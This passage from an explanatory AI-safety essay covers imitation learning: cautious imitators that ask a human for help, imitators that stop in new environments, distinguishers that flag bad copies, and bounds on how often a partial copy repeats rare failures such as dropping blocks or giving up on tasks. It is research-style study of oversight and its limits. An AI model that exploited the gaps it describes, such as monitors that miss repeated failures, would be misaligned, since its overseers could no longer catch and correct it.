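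Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the imitator asks less and less often, and that an event that is very unlikely when the demonstrator acts stays unlikely when the imitator acts. The bound on asking is extremely loose. It limits the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, and in the restaurant example that limit is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ if all the models start with equal weight. The proofs also assume that one of the models is exactly right about the demonstrator, which the researchers say is often unrealistic.

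Cohen and colleagues recommend using this cautious imitator as the reference for the KL penalty. With high probability, it never gives an action more probability than the human does, so a policy that stays close to it stays at least as close to the human. This replaces the rule "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, so Cohen and colleagues couldn't test it. The cautious imitator also rules out slow stacking, because the person never stacks slowly.

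The cautious imitator asks when it doesn't know what the person would do. After enough recordings, all the block-stacking robot's models will predict that the person stacks quickly 95% of the time and drops the pile 5% of the time, so the robot won't ask.

We could change the rule so that the robot also asks whenever it has settled on a quick stack. It would then drop the pile itself in 5% of trials and call the person in the other 95%, where the person would fail one time in 20. Together they would fail in 9.75% of trials, almost twice as often as the person alone, because the robot would fail every trial it didn't hand over.

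Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, consider an imitator that moves to a new environment, such as a self-driving car trained on dry roads and then used in a blizzard. They assume that engineers have full recordings of the expert in the old environment, but that the recordings from the new one omit the expert's actions.

Their algorithm lists the policies that agree with all the full recordings, uses one of them to act, and picks a small set of others as validators. The imitator continues while every validator would take the same action, and stops at the first disagreement. For example, two policies that match the expert on dry roads may steer differently on ice. The recordings from the new environment help the algorithm choose validators that disagree early enough.

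The guarantee limits both how often the imitator stops in the old environment and how much worse than the expert it does in the new one before stopping. With a million candidate policies and a million recordings of each kind, it stops in at most 1.8% of runs in the old environment, and its extra loss in the new one is at most 7.7% of the largest possible loss, with 99% confidence. With 10,000 recordings of each kind, the limits are 20% and 81%. These figures assume that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. Goel and colleagues also study the case where the expert takes over after the stop, so the imitator must also avoid leaving the expert in a situation that is hard to recover from.

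The guarantee weakens as the best available policy departs from the expert more often. Every policy available to the block-stacking robot departs from the person in at least 95% of trials, so the guarantee would be very weak.

### Noticing that the copy is bad

Someone has to notice that the imitation is failing before a developer can add a reward or call in a person. The training score may not show the failure, as in Arbital's Sudoku example.

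Suppose a puzzle has 50 empty squares, and the imitator gives the right digit a probability of 0.9 in each, independently of the others. Its loss is about 0.1 nats per square, or 5.3 for the whole puzzle, and it solves about one puzzle in 194. A perfect copy of someone who words an answer in one of 194 equally likely ways would have about the same loss.

A distinguisher that checks the finished grid mistakes the imitator for a human only when the imitator solves the puzzle correctly, so the distinguisher is about 99.7% accurate. A developer could use it to check every grid and send the incorrect ones to a person.

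For the block-stacking robot, the same check could do the opposite of what the developer wants. If the robot drops the pile as often as the person does, a distinguisher given the speed of each trial will flag the robot's slow stacks but can't tell its collapses from the person's better than chance. The developer would be calling for help whenever the robot succeeded. A distinguisher given only the final position of the blocks would pass the slow stacks, and would still detect it if the robot started dropping the pile more often than the person.

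## How safe is a system that can copy only part of what people do?

Christiano's copycat was appealing because it never does anything its user wouldn't do. In a way, the block-stacking robot meets this standard when it drops the pile, since the person sometimes drops it too. But the person drops one pile in 20 and the robot drops every one, which the standard allows because it limits which acts a copy performs and not how often it performs them.

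How dangerous a mistake is often depends on how frequently it happens. A driver who brakes too late once in 10,000 trips is ordinary, but a car that copied only the late braking would be lethal because it would brake too late on every trip.

### How much more often can a rare act happen?

Under either KL divergence, the best partial copy conditions the person's behaviour on the overlap. It performs each act x there with probability

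p(x) / Z

where p(x) is the person's own probability and Z is the share of the person's behaviour that the imitator can reproduce. So no act becomes more than 1/Z times as frequent as it was for the person, and acts the person never performs stay at zero. In the block example Z is 0.05 and the factor is 20. The same factor limits the average harm, as it would for a quantilizer that picks from the top fraction Z of the person's behaviour.

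A factor of 20 may be tolerable, but long tasks can make Z very small. Suppose the imitator can reproduce 99% of what the person does at each step, independently of the other steps. It can reproduce a whole 100-step task 37% of the time, so Z is 37% and the factor is 2.7. For a 1,000-step task, Z is about 0.004% and the factor is about 23,000.

These large factors apply to whole courses of action. In a task of fixed length, an act the person performs at one step in a million becomes only about 1% more common. The acts whose frequency rises most are those after which little is left to copy, such as giving up. If the person gives up at the start of one in a million 1,000-step tasks, the best copy does so in about 2.3% of them. If the person gives up at the start of one in 1,000, the copy does so in about 96%.

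The bound assumes that the imitator meets its objective exactly, over whole tasks. Likelihood training adds up a separate loss for each step, and a copy that conditioned each step separately would give up on only about one in 1,000 tasks. Reverse KL over whole tasks, or a distinguisher that judges whole attempts, would push the copy towards giving up on 96% of tasks.

Some imitators exceed the bound of 1/Z. When the person collapses the pile in 4% of trials and knocks the blocks off the table in 1%, 1/Z is 20, but a robot that maximises match probability collapses the pile every time, 25 times as often as the person. The robot that can hurry exceeds the bound by more. It can produce both a quick stack and a collapse, so Z is 1 and the bound allows no increase. But the robot can't choose which of the two happens, and it collapses the pile 18 times as often as the person.

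Christiano concluded that developers have no guarantee that the system "won't do anything I wouldn't do", and that the outcome depends on how it approximates an objective it cannot meet. That is slightly too strong for an ideal imitator, which does have the 1/Z guarantee. Extending that guarantee to a real imitator would require showing that training came close enough to the ideal.

### The case that imitation is safe anyway
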